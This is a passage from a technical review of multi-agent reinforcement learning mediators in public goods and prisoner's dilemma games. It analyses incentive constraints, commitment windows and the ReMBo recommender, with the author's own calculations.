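maximise Σ Vⱼ(C) over all members j of C.

It ignores agents outside the coalition, and it does not check whether each member would have been better off outside. The constrained mediator has the same aim but must satisfy two incentive constraints. The member constraint requires that agents gain by joining:

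average Vᵢ(C) ≥ average Vᵢ(C without i), over the coalitions that include i.

The outsider constraint requires that agents do not gain by staying out:

average Vᵢ(C with i) ≥ average Vᵢ(C), over the coalitions that leave i out.

Both constraints use averages because an agent decides whether to join before it knows who else will. The mediator can always satisfy them by copying what the agents would have done by themselves, so satisfying them does not guarantee that the mediator is useful.

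In a one-shot game the two constraints amount to the same condition. Agents choose simultaneously, so agent i's decision to join doesn't affect who else joins, and both constraints compare i's average reward inside the coalition with its average reward outside it. When the condition is violated, however, the member constraint changes how the mediator plays for agent i, while the outsider constraint changes how it plays for the others when i is absent.

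Training enforces the constraints with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable penalties. When choosing member i's move, the constrained mediator maximises

Σ Vⱼ(C) over members j + λᵢ Vᵢ(C) − Σ μⱼ Vⱼ(C) over outsiders j.

The multiplier λᵢ gives extra weight to member i's own reward, and μⱼ counts outsider j's reward against the mediator. Each training step updates them as follows:

log λᵢ ← log λᵢ − α [Vᵢ(C) − Vᵢ(C without i)]

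log μⱼ ← log μⱼ − α [Vⱼ(C with j) − Vⱼ(C)]

The logarithms keep the multipliers positive, and α, set to 0.001 in these experiments, controls how fast they adjust. Suppose an outsider earns 4/3 and would earn 1 by joining. The bracket is then −1/3, so μⱼ rises by about 0.03% per update and, at that rate, doubles in about 2,080 updates. If the outsider would earn more by joining, μⱼ falls. Training on the public goods game lasted 20,000 iterations, so the multipliers had time to change a great deal.

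Ivanov and colleagues insist that the μ term does not punish outsiders, because it only makes members cooperate less often when someone stays out of the coalition. That is true in this game, where the worst a coalition can do to an outsider is contribute nothing. The outsider then earns 0, as it would have without a mediator. Members who withhold their contributions also keep their own units, so this game has no equivalent of the costly punishment that kept agents away from the Punishing Mediator in Cleanup.

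The λ term is more questionable. A contribution by member i lowers that member's payoff by 1 − n/N after its share of the proceeds, and λᵢ affects only i's own move. A larger λᵢ therefore makes the mediator less willing to contribute on i's behalf, even if i does badly in the coalition because the other members contribute too little. In a full coalition, the mediator stops contributing for i once λᵢ exceeds (n − 1)/(1 − n/N). That threshold is 3 in the three-agent game, 1.25 with ten agents and 5 with 25. Ivanov and colleagues restricted λᵢ to i's own move to make it easier to trace rewards back to the moves that caused them. They do not report the values the multipliers reached.

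### The prisoner's dilemma as a first check

The naive mediator should be enough with two agents, because an outsider never faces a cooperating coalition it could exploit. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each agent 2 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector 7, and they averaged the results over 50 training runs.

Without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With the naive mediator, the two agents opted in 96.0% and 96.7% of the time. The mediator cooperated on behalf of each agent with probability 0.979 when both joined and about 0.01 when only one did. If these choices are independent, about 89% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The mediator learned the conditional rule that theory recommends.

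*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) later reported more mixed results from a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, using the code Ivanov and colleagues had released as a baseline for a new method. Over ten runs, the naive mediator came second to the new method and well ahead of independent learners, which always ended in mutual defection. The constrained mediator did worse than the naive one and settled on neither cooperation nor defection. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the critics may have estimated rewards badly because each agent treats the others as part of the environment, and that the changing multipliers kept altering the mediator's objective.

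The λ term may also explain the failure. In Zhu and colleagues' game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. If the mediator picks each member's move separately, each cooperative move changes its objective by 2 − 1 − λ, so defection for both members scores higher once λ exceeds 1. Early in training, an agent can easily do worse by joining the unskilled mediator than by defecting alone, which would push λ up. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. Even so, the failure suggests that the constraints can do harm in a game where they aren't needed.

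### Three agents and the temptation to stay out

In the three-agent game with a multiplier of 2, a lone contributor loses 1/3, while two contributors gain 1/3 each. The naive mediator therefore contributes whenever at least two agents have joined.

Under that rule, if two agents have joined, the third earns 4/3 by staying out and keeping its unit, but only 1 by joining. Neither member gains by leaving, because the mediator would stop contributing for the other and the leaver's reward would drop from 1/3 to 0. This is therefore an equilibrium with two members and one free-rider. Total welfare is two thirds of the maximum and is divided very unequally.

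Ivanov and colleagues observed almost exactly this. The average reward was 0.652, on a scale where 1 stands for full cooperation, and agents opted in 65.8% of the time. In most runs, two agents probably joined almost every time while the third almost never did. The opt-in rate would also fit an equilibrium in which every agent independently opts in two thirds of the time. But coalitions would then often have only one member, so the mediator would contribute for about 89% of the agents that joined, and the average reward would be 0.593. The measured contribution rate was 98.5%.

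The constrained mediator can remove the temptation by contributing with a lower probability when an agent stays out. Let p be the probability that it contributes for each member of a two-agent coalition. The outsider expects 4p/3, and at p = 0.75 this equals the 1 it would get by joining. Each member then expects p/3, or 0.25, instead of the 1/3 it would get if the mediator always contributed. A higher p would tempt the third agent to leave, and a lower p would reduce the members' payoffs more than necessary.

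The mediator learned to contribute with probability 0.774 for a coalition of two and 0.996 for a coalition of three. Ivanov and colleagues were surprised that it came close to the ideal mixture, and they credit the agents, which start to exploit the mediator as soon as it contributes too often. The multipliers help explain this. If λ and μ are the same for all agents, contributing for one member of a two-member coalition is worth (1 − λ − 2μ)/3 to the mediator. When outsiders profit, μ rises until this amount turns negative and the mediator contributes less. Outsiders then do better by joining, so μ falls and the mediator contributes more again. These effects balance at a probability of 0.75.

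A harsher mediator could contribute only when all three agents opt in. Unanimous opting in would still be an equilibrium, and a more secure one, since a lone outsider would get 0 instead of 1. But the milder 0.75 rule gives an agent more reason to join when the others are unlikely to. If each of the other two agents opts in with probability q, joining raises an agent's expected reward by q(1 − q)/2 under the 0.75 rule and by q² under the all-or-nothing rule. At q = 0.1 these gains are 0.045 and 0.01. Above q = 1/3 the harsher rule gives the stronger incentive, and at q = 0.9 the gains are 0.045 and 0.81. This supports Ivanov and colleagues' argument that agents discover full cooperation more easily if incomplete coalitions are also rewarded, but it also shows that under the milder rule the incentive to join becomes weak as the coalition nears completion.

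### The Pareto rule has the same weakness

The Pareto Mediator, which protects members from being worse off than their submitted moves would leave them, does no better with three agents. Suppose all three submit "keep", which would give them 0, and two of them delegate. If the mediator contributes for both, which produces the highest total its constraint allows, each gets 1/3. The third agent gets 4/3, more than the 1 each agent would get if the third also delegated and the mediator contributed for everyone.

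The rule cannot deter this because it maximises the members' rewards while taking the outsider's move as given. It would never have them contribute with probability 0.75 when contributing for certain gives them more. McAleer and colleagues warn that with more than two players, "not delegating may sometimes weakly dominate delegating". Delegating is not weakly dominated in the public goods game, because an agent gains 1/3 by delegating if exactly one of the others has done so. But the predicted outcome under the Pareto rule is still two members and one free-rider, the same as with the naive mediator, so the 100% delegation in two-player Cleanup is little evidence of what would happen with a third agent.

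### How lenient the mediator can be in a larger group

Ivanov and colleagues work out the threshold only for three agents. The following extension to N agents is not in their paper. An agent that leaves a full coalition saves 1 − n/N, the net cost of its own contribution. It loses n/N for each contribution that the mediator withholds in response. Leaving stops being worthwhile when the mediator withholds, on average, at least

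(1 − n/N) ÷ (n/N) = N/n − 1

contributions out of the N − 1 that remain. The highest safe probability of contributing with one agent missing is therefore

1 − (N/n − 1)/(N − 1).

For N = 3 and n = 2, the mediator must withhold half a contribution out of two, which again gives 0.75. In the ten-agent game with n = 2, it must withhold four out of nine, so the probability is at most 0.556. In the 25-agent game with n = 5, it must withhold four out of 24, so the limit is 0.833.

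This is enough to make unanimous opting in an equilibrium. If the mediator also wants to give agents a reason to join coalitions that are already incomplete, it needs a limit for every size. Let pₘ be the probability of contributing for each member of a coalition of m. An outsider gets pₘ × nm/N and would get pₘ₊₁ × (n(m + 1)/N − 1) by joining, so staying out is no better than joining if

pₘ ≤ pₘ₊₁ × (m + 1 − N/n)/m.

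Starting from certain contribution in a full coalition gives the most lenient schedule that removes the temptation at every size:

| Agents missing | 3 agents, n = 2 | 10 agents, n = 2 | 25 agents, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.750 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| Two | 0 | 0.278 | 0.688 |
| Three | – | 0.119 | 0.563 |
| Four | – | 0.040 | 0.456 |

The 0 in the three-agent column reflects the mediator's objective, since a single member always loses by contributing. A larger group alone doesn't make the schedule harsher, and the 25-agent schedule is milder than the ten-agent one. In both games, each contribution returns 1/5 of a unit to every agent, so a defector loses the same amount for each contribution the coalition withholds, but the larger coalition has more contributions to withhold.

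The schedule also deters groups from leaving, because an outsider's reward falls with each additional agent that leaves. In the ten-agent game, an agent that leaves alone gets 1, the same as if it had stayed, but two that leave together get only 0.44 each.

### Results for 3, 10 and 25 agents

Ivanov and colleagues averaged the following results over ten training runs:

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
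|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier n | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Reward without a mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Naive mediator** | | | |
| Reward | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Opt-in rate | 0.658 | 0.159 | 0.121 |
| Mediator's contribution rate | 0.985 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| **Constrained mediator** | | | |
| Reward | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Opt-in rate | 0.916 | 0.961 | 0.933 |
| Mediator's contribution rate | 0.959 | 0.858 | 0.817 |

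For the one-shot game, the published conference paper and Ivanov and colleagues' later, slightly revised version both give a multiplier of n = 2 for ten agents and n = 5 for 25. They use n = 5 with ten agents only in the repeated game. If n were 5 for ten agents in the one-shot game, a coalition would need only three members to profit, and the naive mediator's failure would be much harder to explain.

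The multipliers also make it harder to isolate the effect of group size. A contribution returns 2/3 of a unit to each agent in the group of three and 1/5 in the other two, so going from three agents to ten changes both the group size and the severity of the dilemma. The constrained mediator's reward barely changed between ten and 25 agents, and this is better evidence that it can handle larger groups because only that comparison keeps the return constant.

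### Why the naive mediator collapsed

A coalition of m members that all contribute earns nm/N − 1 per member. It breaks even when m = N/n, which is 1.5 members in the three-agent game and five in the other two. The naive mediator therefore needs at least two members in the group of three, and at least six in the groups of ten and 25, for members to gain from contributing. At its final opt-in rates, the average coalition had only 1.6 members in the group of ten and 3.0 in the group of 25. The mediator was right not to contribute for coalitions that small. But if it doesn't contribute, opting in earns an agent the same as keeping its unit, so agents have no reason to opt back in.

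Both games have an equilibrium with some cooperation, so break-even size is not the whole explanation. If exactly six agents join, each earns 0.2 and would get 0 by leaving, while each outsider earns 1.2 and would get 0.4 by joining. On the table's scale, the average reward would then be 0.6 with ten agents and 0.24 with 25. Ivanov and colleagues measured only 0.005 and 0.014, so the agents did not find these equilibria.

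The incentives at the start of training may explain this. Suppose that untrained agents choose at random among their three moves, so each opts in a third of the time, and that the mediator has already learned its naive rule. An agent then gains from opting in if it brings the coalition up to the required size, and loses if the coalition was already large enough without it. On average, opting in yields a gain of 0.11 with three agents, a loss of 0.013 with ten, and a loss of 0.67 with 25.

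Cooperation therefore fails in the two larger groups for different reasons. In the group of ten, random coalitions reach six members in only 8% of games, so opting in rarely achieves anything. In the group of 25, they reach six members in 89% of games, so an agent can nearly always count on the others to contribute. Agents learn to leave until the coalition is too small to benefit from contributing. The mediator then stops contributing, and the last members have no reason to stay.

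A mediator can give agents an incentive to join by waiting for a larger coalition. If it contributed only when seven or more of the ten agents opted in, a randomly choosing agent would gain 0.007 on average by opting in. This advantage is tiny, but it grows as others learn to join. The outsider constraint pushes the mediator towards waiting by making it less generous to incomplete coalitions. It is uncertain whether this is how the constrained mediator escaped the collapse, because the experiment applied both constraints together and tested neither alone.

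### What the constrained averages conceal

A coalition can often be incomplete even when each agent's opt-in rate is high. If ten agents each opt in 96.1% of the time independently, all ten do so in about 67% of games. With 25 agents at 93.3%, all of them opt in in only 18% of games. A mediator that contributed only when every agent opted in would therefore not have contributed in most 25-agent games, so the constrained mediator must have contributed for many incomplete coalitions.

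In this game the average reward, on a scale from 0 for no contributions to 1 for full cooperation, equals the share of agents that contribute, so the results can be compared with the lenient schedule above. If agents opt in independently 96.1% of the time, the schedule predicts an average reward of 0.820 with ten agents, very close to the measured 0.827. With 25 agents it predicts 0.707, well below the measured 0.817. The mediator in the largest group apparently followed a different rule, perhaps contributing almost always above some coalition size and rarely below it.

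The 25-agent figures are odd in another way. If 93.3% of agents opt in and the mediator contributes for 81.7% of those, about 76% of all agents contribute through it. To bring the total up to 81.7%, the few outsiders would have to contribute most of the time, which selfish agents would not do. The averages could fit if the runs differed sharply, for instance if about eight of the ten reached nearly full cooperation and the other two mostly failed. Ivanov and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so it is unclear whether the constrained mediator succeeds moderately every time or occasionally fails completely. The difference would matter to anyone relying on a single trained mediator.

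### Is the outcome an equilibrium by design?

Ivanov and colleagues claim that with their approach "any emergent behaviour is by design an equilibrium", because agents maximise their own rewards and can deviate whenever they find it beneficial. But training agents to maximise their rewards does not guarantee that they succeed. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, an agent can learn only from moves it still tries, and the mediator and the other agents keep changing while it learns. The training method also rewards each agent slightly for behaving unpredictably, to keep it exploring, so the final policies need not maximise the game's own rewards exactly.

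Neither version of the paper reports the direct test, which is to look for a best reply to the frozen mediator and agents. This would not require training a new agent, because the game has only three possible moves and the payoffs are known.

For three agents, the published averages allow a rough check of whether the outcome is an equilibrium. If each of the other two agents opts in 91.6% of the time, and the mediator contributes with probability 0.996 when three agents opt in, 0.774 when two do and 0 when one does, an agent expects 0.875 from opting in and 0.866 from staying out and keeping its unit. (Staying out and contributing is always worse than keeping.) An agent that opted in 91.6% of the time could therefore have gained by always opting in, but by less than 0.001 per game. On these averages, the outcome is only approximately an equilibrium.

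The same calculation suggests why the agents sometimes stayed out. A contribution probability of 0.774 is slightly too high to deter free-riding when both of the others are certain to join, because staying out would then earn 1.03 and joining 0.996. The two options pay equally when the others opt in 93.5% of the time, which is close to the measured 91.6%. Some free-riding therefore survives under the constrained mediator. The agents' incentives limit it, though the reward for exploration may account for part of it.

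This check isn't possible for 10 or 25 agents, because Ivanov and colleagues give the mediator's contribution probability by coalition size only for the group of three. The larger groups need it most, since an agent there gains 0.8 by staying out whenever the mediator fails to detect this or respond. Passing the check would also not be much of an achievement by itself, because the collapse with ten agents is an equilibrium too. When the naive mediator never contributes, an agent earns 0 whether it opts in or keeps its unit.

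## Repeated contributions: how long agents must commit, and who gains

In the one-shot public goods game, opting in binds an agent for a single decision. Ivanov and colleagues also ran a ten-turn version in which agents opted in either for one turn at a time or for the whole game. With three agents and the naive mediator, which only maximises the coalition's reward, extending the commitment from one turn to ten raised the average reward from 0.145 to 0.963, where 1 is full cooperation. Part of that gain comes from the way rewards compound in this game.

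### A game in which contributions compound

Each agent starts with one unit. On each turn it either contributes half of what it holds or keeps everything. The pot is again multiplied by n and split equally among all agents, who carry their holdings into the next turn. An agent observes only its own holding and the turn number.

Ivanov and colleagues don't work through the compounding, but it can be calculated for three agents that start with one unit each and n = 2. If all three contribute, an agent with one unit puts in half a unit and gets one unit back, so its holding grows by a factor of 1.5 per turn. After ten turns each agent has 57.7 units. If only two contribute, each of them keeps half its holding and gets back an amount equal to two thirds of its holding, a growth factor of 7/6. After ten turns they have 4.7 units each and the free-rider has 15.7. The three then have 25.0 units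 in total, 14.5% of the 173.0 they would have if all contributed. Excluding the three starting units, they make 13.0% of the possible gain.

The measured results, averaged over ten training runs, were as follows. The multiplier was 2 for three agents and 5 for ten.

| | 3 agents, 1-turn window | 3 agents, 10-turn window | 10 agents, 1-turn window | 10 agents, 10-turn window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
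| Reward without a mediator | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Naive mediator** | | | | |
| Reward | 0.145 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.788 |
| Opt-in rate | 0.667 | 0.991 | 0.079 | 0.852 |
| Mediator's contribution rate | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.159 | 0.932 |
| **Constrained mediator** | | | | |
| Reward | 0.478 | 0.986 | 0.729 | 0.787 |
| Opt-in rate | 0.800 | 0.995 | 0.898 | 0.907 |
| Mediator's contribution rate | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.945 | 0.941 |

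The reward appears to be the agents' final holdings as a share of what full cooperation would give them. If none of the three agents ever contributes, each ends with one unit, which is 1/57.7, or 0.017, on that scale. The agents without a mediator scored 0.017 and 0.019.

### A free-rider that harmed itself

With three agents, one-turn windows and the naive mediator, two thirds of agents opted in, the mediator almost always contributed for them, and the reward was 0.145. These results match the calculation for two contributors and one free-rider. The same agent must have stayed out for most or all of a game, because the expected reward would have been 0.308 if a randomly chosen agent had stayed out each turn. A permanent free-rider reduces the reward more because a growing share of the group's wealth never enters the pot.

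Ivanov and colleagues describe the third agent as exploiting the mediator, as in the one-shot game. But in the repeated game, free-riding also hurt the third agent, which ended with 15.7 units and would have had 57.7 by joining on every turn, provided the other two kept joining. If it had joined on the first turn alone, it would have lost 0.17 units immediately but gained 3.8 by the end, because the other two would have been richer and so would have contributed more on every later turn. A coalition of two with one permanent outsider is therefore not an equilibrium of the repeated game, although it is one in the one-shot game.

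The agents probably missed this because of how they learn. An agent that joins on the first turn holds 1.50 units afterwards, while one that stays out holds 1.67. The benefit of joining is that the others then hold 1.50 each instead of 1.17, but the agent's critic, the network that estimates its future reward, takes as input only the agent's own holding and the turn number. With a one-turn window, each update combines the immediate reward with the critic's estimate, so joining looks like a loss. With a ten-turn window, the update for joining uses the rewards from all ten turns, including any gain from the others' greater wealth.

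The following figures, again not from the paper, compare an agent's holding at the end of windows of different lengths if the other two agents join:

| Window | Agent joins | Agent stays out and keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 2 turns | 2.25 | 2.44 |
| 3 turns | 3.38 | 3.35 |
| 5 turns | 7.59 | 5.65 |
| 10 turns | 57.7 | 15.7 |

An agent that looks only at its own holding at the end of the window should therefore start to prefer joining once the window is about three turns long. The same calculation for ten agents and n = 5 also gives three turns. Ivanov and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so the window length needed in practice is unknown.

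The table also shows how the naive mediator could succeed with a ten-turn window after failing in the one-shot game. An agent that stays out for all ten turns and keeps everything ends with about a quarter of what it would have had by joining, so the mediator has little free-riding to deter. This depends on the compounding. If three agents instead played the one-shot game ten times, with a fresh unit each time, an agent that always stayed out would earn 4/3 per turn and one that joined would earn 1, so a ten-turn window would not stop free-riding under the naive mediator.

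### Why the constraints helped only partly

The constrained mediator, whose training also accounts for whether agents gain by joining, raised the reward for three agents with one-turn windows to 0.478, with an opt-in rate of 80%. Very different behaviour could produce similar averages. If four of the ten runs ended in full cooperation and six had a permanent free-rider, the opt-in rate would be 80% and the reward 0.487. If instead all three agents joined on four turns in ten and a randomly chosen agent stayed out on the other six, the opt-in rate would be the same and the reward 0.493.

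In either case the mediator almost never withheld a contribution, although its coalitions were often incomplete. In the one-shot game, it learned to withhold about 23% of the time when one of three agents was missing. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the result may be weaker because they gave each agent a single constant multiplier for the whole game, or because one-turn commitment limits what a mediator can do.

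A constant multiplier suits this game badly. When all three agents hold the same amount, a mediator that contributes with probability 0.75 for a coalition of two can deter an outsider from free-riding, if the outsider considers only the present turn. But joining means contributing half of one's holding, so the outsider has to give up more as it gets richer. By the tenth turn, a permanent free-rider holds more than three times as much as each member, and the mediator could contribute with a probability of at most 0.19 and still deter it. The mediator also has to choose this probability without knowing the outsider's holding.

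Another explanation fits the high contribution rate better. The mediator's critic sees everyone's holdings during training, so it could have learned, correctly, that an outsider gains in the long run by joining. The incentive constraint would then be satisfied without the mediator having to withhold anything. The outsider's own critic lacks this information, so the outsider would keep free-riding. A simple test would be to give the agents' critics everyone's holdings, but no one seems to have published one.

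### Ten agents

With ten agents and n = 5, full cooperation triples each agent's holding every turn, multiplying it 59,049-fold by the end. Small lapses therefore greatly reduce the reward, and one permanent free-rider among nine contributors cuts it to 0.43. The naive mediator failed completely with one-turn windows, when only 7.9% of agents opted in, but reached a reward of 0.788 with a ten-turn window. This is strong evidence that the window matters when the mediator ignores the agents' incentives.

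The evidence is much weaker for the constrained mediator. Its reward rose from 0.729 to 0.787 and its opt-in rate from 89.8% to 90.7%. One failed run in ten can lower the average reward by 0.1, which is more than the increase in reward here, and some runs probably did fail. If all the one-turn runs had been alike, about 85% of agents would have contributed through the mediator each turn, and the reward would have been only about 0.35. Unless the outsiders were contributing on their own, some runs must have come close to full cooperation while others did badly.

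Ivanov and colleagues attribute the incomplete opting in to the greater complexity of the ten-agent game. But with one-turn windows, the constrained mediator did better with ten agents than with three. The higher multiplier may make deterrence easier in the larger group. If holdings are equal and one agent leaves a full coalition, the mediator has to withhold a ninth of the remaining agents' contributions to make leaving unprofitable on that turn, compared with a quarter in the smaller group. As in the one-shot experiments, the effect of group size can't be separated from that of the multiplier.

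### A cost now for a benefit later

The general argument for longer windows is that the incentive constraints only have to hold on average. With a one-turn window, an agent must do at least as well inside the coalition as outside it at every step, whereas a window of k steps requires this only over each block of k steps. Ivanov and colleagues isolated this effect in a two-step prisoner's dilemma. The second step is their usual game, in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays nothing. The first step differs only in that mutual cooperation pays the first agent −1 and the second agent 4.

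The naive mediator cooperates for both agents in both steps, since this maximises their total reward. When agents could opt in separately at each step, the first agent did so 1.3% of the time in the first step and 99.7% in the second, while the second agent did so 99.96% and 92.9% of the time. When opting in covered both steps, the rates were 99.1% for the first agent and 99.95% for the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, opting in for both steps gave the first agent −1 + 0.99 × 2 = 0.98, compared with 0 for staying out. The opt-in rates are averages over 50 runs. Without a mediator, the agents almost always defected.

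The payoffs imply the following undiscounted rewards, if small departures from these patterns are ignored:

| | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step window | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two-step window | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The longer window raises social welfare by 3 but halves the first agent's reward. That agent still opts in 99.1% of the time because it would otherwise get nothing, but it would choose the shorter window if it could.

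A mediator with a memory might achieve the same total without binding the first agent, by refusing to cooperate in the second step unless both agents had joined in the first. The first agent would then choose between a total of 1 and a total of 0, and would remain free to leave after the first step. However, a mediator that maximises the coalition's reward would not carry out this threat, because by the second step cooperation is better for both members whatever happened earlier. Someone would have to commit the mediator to its rule in advance. The mediator in this experiment could not follow such a rule, because its input does not record who joined before.

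A model without a mediator shows a similar split between the agent that commits and the one that benefits. In *Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* (2026), the interaction between two agents can collapse, and one agent can revive it by continuing to make offers until its partner responds. One-step commitments revived 48.5% of the collapsed runs. When the agent could choose its own commitment length and gave enough weight to distant rewards, it revived all of them. But the agent that committed earned 0.62–0.70 and its partner 0.68–0.76, because the committing agent bore the losses from offers that its partner did not return.

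### An agent that refuses to be sacrificed

The two-step game gives the disadvantaged agent some compensation later. Ivanov and colleagues also designed a one-step game in which the mediator has to create the compensation itself. This is the prisoner's dilemma with sacrifice mentioned earlier, in which the second agent can also give up its own payoff to raise the total. The payoffs are:

| Second agent's move | If the first agent defects | If the first agent cooperates |
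|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 for each | 0 for the first, 3 for the second |
| Cooperate | 3 for the first, 0 for the second | 2 for each |
| Sacrifice | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 5 for the first, 0 for the second |

Sacrifice gives the highest total, so the naive mediator chose it 85% of the time when both agents joined. The second agent, which would get 1 by defecting, almost never opted in. The first agent opted in 60.7% of the time, but only because its partner was defecting independently, so it earned 1 whether it joined or defected. Ivanov and colleagues propose the opt-in rate as a general measure of cooperation, but this example is a reason for caution, since one agent usually joined a mediator that produced no cooperation.

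The constrained mediator found a mixture of outcomes that both agents accepted. When both joined, it chose mutual cooperation 60.1% of the time and sacrifice 39.8% of the time. The agents opted in 99.5% and 98.2% of the time, and social welfare was about 4.35. The highest social welfare that the second agent would accept is 4.5, which comes from choosing the two outcomes equally often. The second agent's expected payoff is then 1, the same as it would get by defecting.

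The mediator arrives at a mixture through λ, the multiplier on the second agent's reward. If the first agent's multiplier is negligible, the mediator's objective is 4 + 2λ under mutual cooperation and 5 under sacrifice, so the two are equal at λ = 0.5. Because λ rises when the second agent loses by joining and falls when that agent gains, λ tends to stay near 0.5, where the mediator can mix the two outcomes.

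This process protects the second agent from a loss but gives it little of the gain. With the learned mixture, the first agent expects about 3.19 and the second about 1.20. Compared with mutual defection, the first gains 2.19 and the second 0.20, so the first gets 92% of the benefit. With the optimal 50–50 mixture, it would get all of it. Plain mutual cooperation would have given each agent a gain of 1, with total welfare only 0.5 below that optimum. Ivanov and colleagues call the mediator's strategy fair because members do at least as well as they would on their own. That is a minimal standard, and a mediator that maximises total welfare will reduce an agent's payoff to that minimum whenever others gain more than the agent loses.

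Even in this one-step game, the second agent has to commit briefly, accepting an average payoff of 1.20 before the mediator chooses an outcome. If it could withdraw after seeing the choice, it would do so whenever the mediator picked sacrifice, and the arrangement would fail.

### What a high opt-in rate means when nobody can leave

In the ten-turn game, each agent decides ten times whether to use the mediator if windows last one turn, but only once if the window lasts ten. The 99.5% opt-in rate for three agents under the constrained mediator therefore means that agents preferred ten turns with the mediator to ten turns without it. It doesn't show whether they would have stayed if they could have left halfway through.

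Agents would have the strongest incentive to leave on the last turn. After nine turns of full cooperation, each of three agents holds 38.4 units. An agent that stays in ends with 57.7. If it could leave, keep its 38.4 units and still share in what the mediator contributed for the other two, it would end with 64.1.

Under the naive mediator, the ten-turn window doesn't fully prevent this. An agent could decline to join at the start, contribute on its own for nine turns and keep everything on the tenth, which would also give it 64.1 units. The high opt-in rate suggests that the agents rarely found this strategy, but a new selfish agent trained against the others might. The constrained mediator could in principle learn to make the strategy unprofitable by contributing less when the coalition is incomplete. The published averages don't show whether it did, because incomplete coalitions were rare.

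A more recent experiment, though it had no mediator, suggests that trained agents do in practice learn to stop giving near the end of a game. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports tests of a model trained on collective rewards in a public goods game with several rounds. Nobody contributed in the final round in 23% of runs at training step 100, and in 71% from step 150 onwards. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed close to the maximum throughout training.

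Short commitments can also remove the temptation. Zhu and colleagues let agents make commitments that last for one step and take effect only if everyone agrees. If selfish agents keep their holdings whenever the agreement fails, an agent in the compounding game would lose by refusing on any turn, including the last. With equal holdings of one unit, it would end the turn with 1.5 units by agreeing and 1 by refusing. It could still change its mind a turn later. Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, likewise find that commitments made through a mediator and conditional on what others do can raise contributions. But when unanimity is required, one refusal blocks the whole agreement. If ten agents each independently agree 90% of the time, all ten agree on only 35% of turns.

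The freedom to leave may support cooperation in some settings. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), agents that abstain from a public goods game can suppress the spread of defectors. Abstaining differs from leaving a mediator's coalition, because an outsider in the experiments above still receives its share of the pot. The freedom to leave also protects agents against a bad mediator. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator had no interests of its own, so their agents risked little by giving up that protection for ten turns, unlike the agents that delegated to self-interested centres in the thirty-agent game described earlier.

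## Recommendations that agents are free to ignore

A mediator that only recommends actions cannot bind an agent for even one step, unlike the mediators in the delegation experiments, which act on agents' behalf. Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, trained neural networks to make such recommendations and measured how much an agent could gain by ignoring them. Agents could gain less by ignoring these recommendations than by ignoring those of policies trained only to maximise the group's total reward. But the games did not include Harvest, Cleanup or a public goods game, and no agent decided for itself whether to follow the recommendations.

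### Advice given once, in public

The method, called ReMBo, is for games in which each agent has a private type that affects its rewards, such as a driver's destination. Every agent reports a type, truthfully or not, and the network uses all the reports to produce a complete policy for each agent. The agents then play the game without further guidance. Guresti and colleagues compare this to a routing app that collects destinations and returns routes.

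The recommended policies are public and deterministic, and they depend only on the current state of the game, not on its history. The private lottery that raised payoffs in Chicken works only if each agent's recommendation is hidden from the other, because an agent told to yield would stand firm if it knew that the other would yield too. ReMBo cannot use such lotteries, so its recommendations do not need to be secret.

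The restriction to the current state matters more for social dilemmas. A threat to punish defection requires memory, and a ReMBo policy can respond to a past defection only if the state still contains some trace of it. In a repeated matrix game, the state contains no record of past moves, so each agent makes the same move in every round. Repetition therefore does not deter defection, and a recommendation to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fails as it does in a single round.

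### The gain from disobeying and the gain from staying out

Guresti and colleagues measure two incentives. The first is agent i's gain from lying about its type and disobeying the advice together:

average over types of max [Uᵢ(i's best policy, given the others' policies after i's lie) − Uᵢ(honesty and obedience)].

Here Uᵢ is the agent's expected discounted reward, and the maximum covers every combination of report and policy, because a lie may be useful only to an agent that intends to disobey. For example, a driver could report a false destination to clear a road and then take that road. The gain can't be negative, since the options include reporting honestly and obeying.

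The second measure is how much an agent gains by not taking part. When an agent reports nothing, it receives no advice, and the network gives the other agents a separate set of policies. The measure compares what the agent would earn from its best reply to those policies with what it would earn by taking part and obeying.

In both formulas, the agent chooses its deviation knowing every agent's type. A real agent would have to choose its lie with less information, so the first measure can overstate the temptation to lie. But both measures cover only deviations by a single agent while everyone else obeys.

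ReMBo's training objective is the total reward minus a penalty for each of the two gains. In the experiments, the penalties had weights between 20 and 100, compared with 1 for the total reward. Training can still leave some of either gain in place if that raises the total reward enough, so a trained recommender does not necessarily satisfy the incentive constraints exactly.

### How training finds the deviations

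ReMBo trains critics alongside the recommender to estimate temptation, because measuring it exactly would require training a new selfish agent to exploit the recommender after each update, which would be far too slow. One critic estimates what agent i would earn by taking each possible action now and acting in its own interest from then on, while the others follow their advice. Another estimates what i would earn by obeying throughout. For every possible lie and every action, the penalty adds any amount by which the first estimate exceeds the second.

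Another set of networks handles the case where agent i stays out. One learns agent i's best policy, and another learns policies for the remaining agents. The remaining agents' policies have no effect when everyone takes part, so training can make them as harmful to agent i as possible.

All the networks learn from a shared store of past play. During training, the recommender chooses every agent's actions, apart from random exploration. This avoids the early losses that drove agents away from the Punishing Mediator in Cleanup. Because ReMBo's agents don't have to discover through their own losses that staying out is unprofitable, the experiments don't show whether independent learners would discover it.

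### Chicken and Stag Hunt

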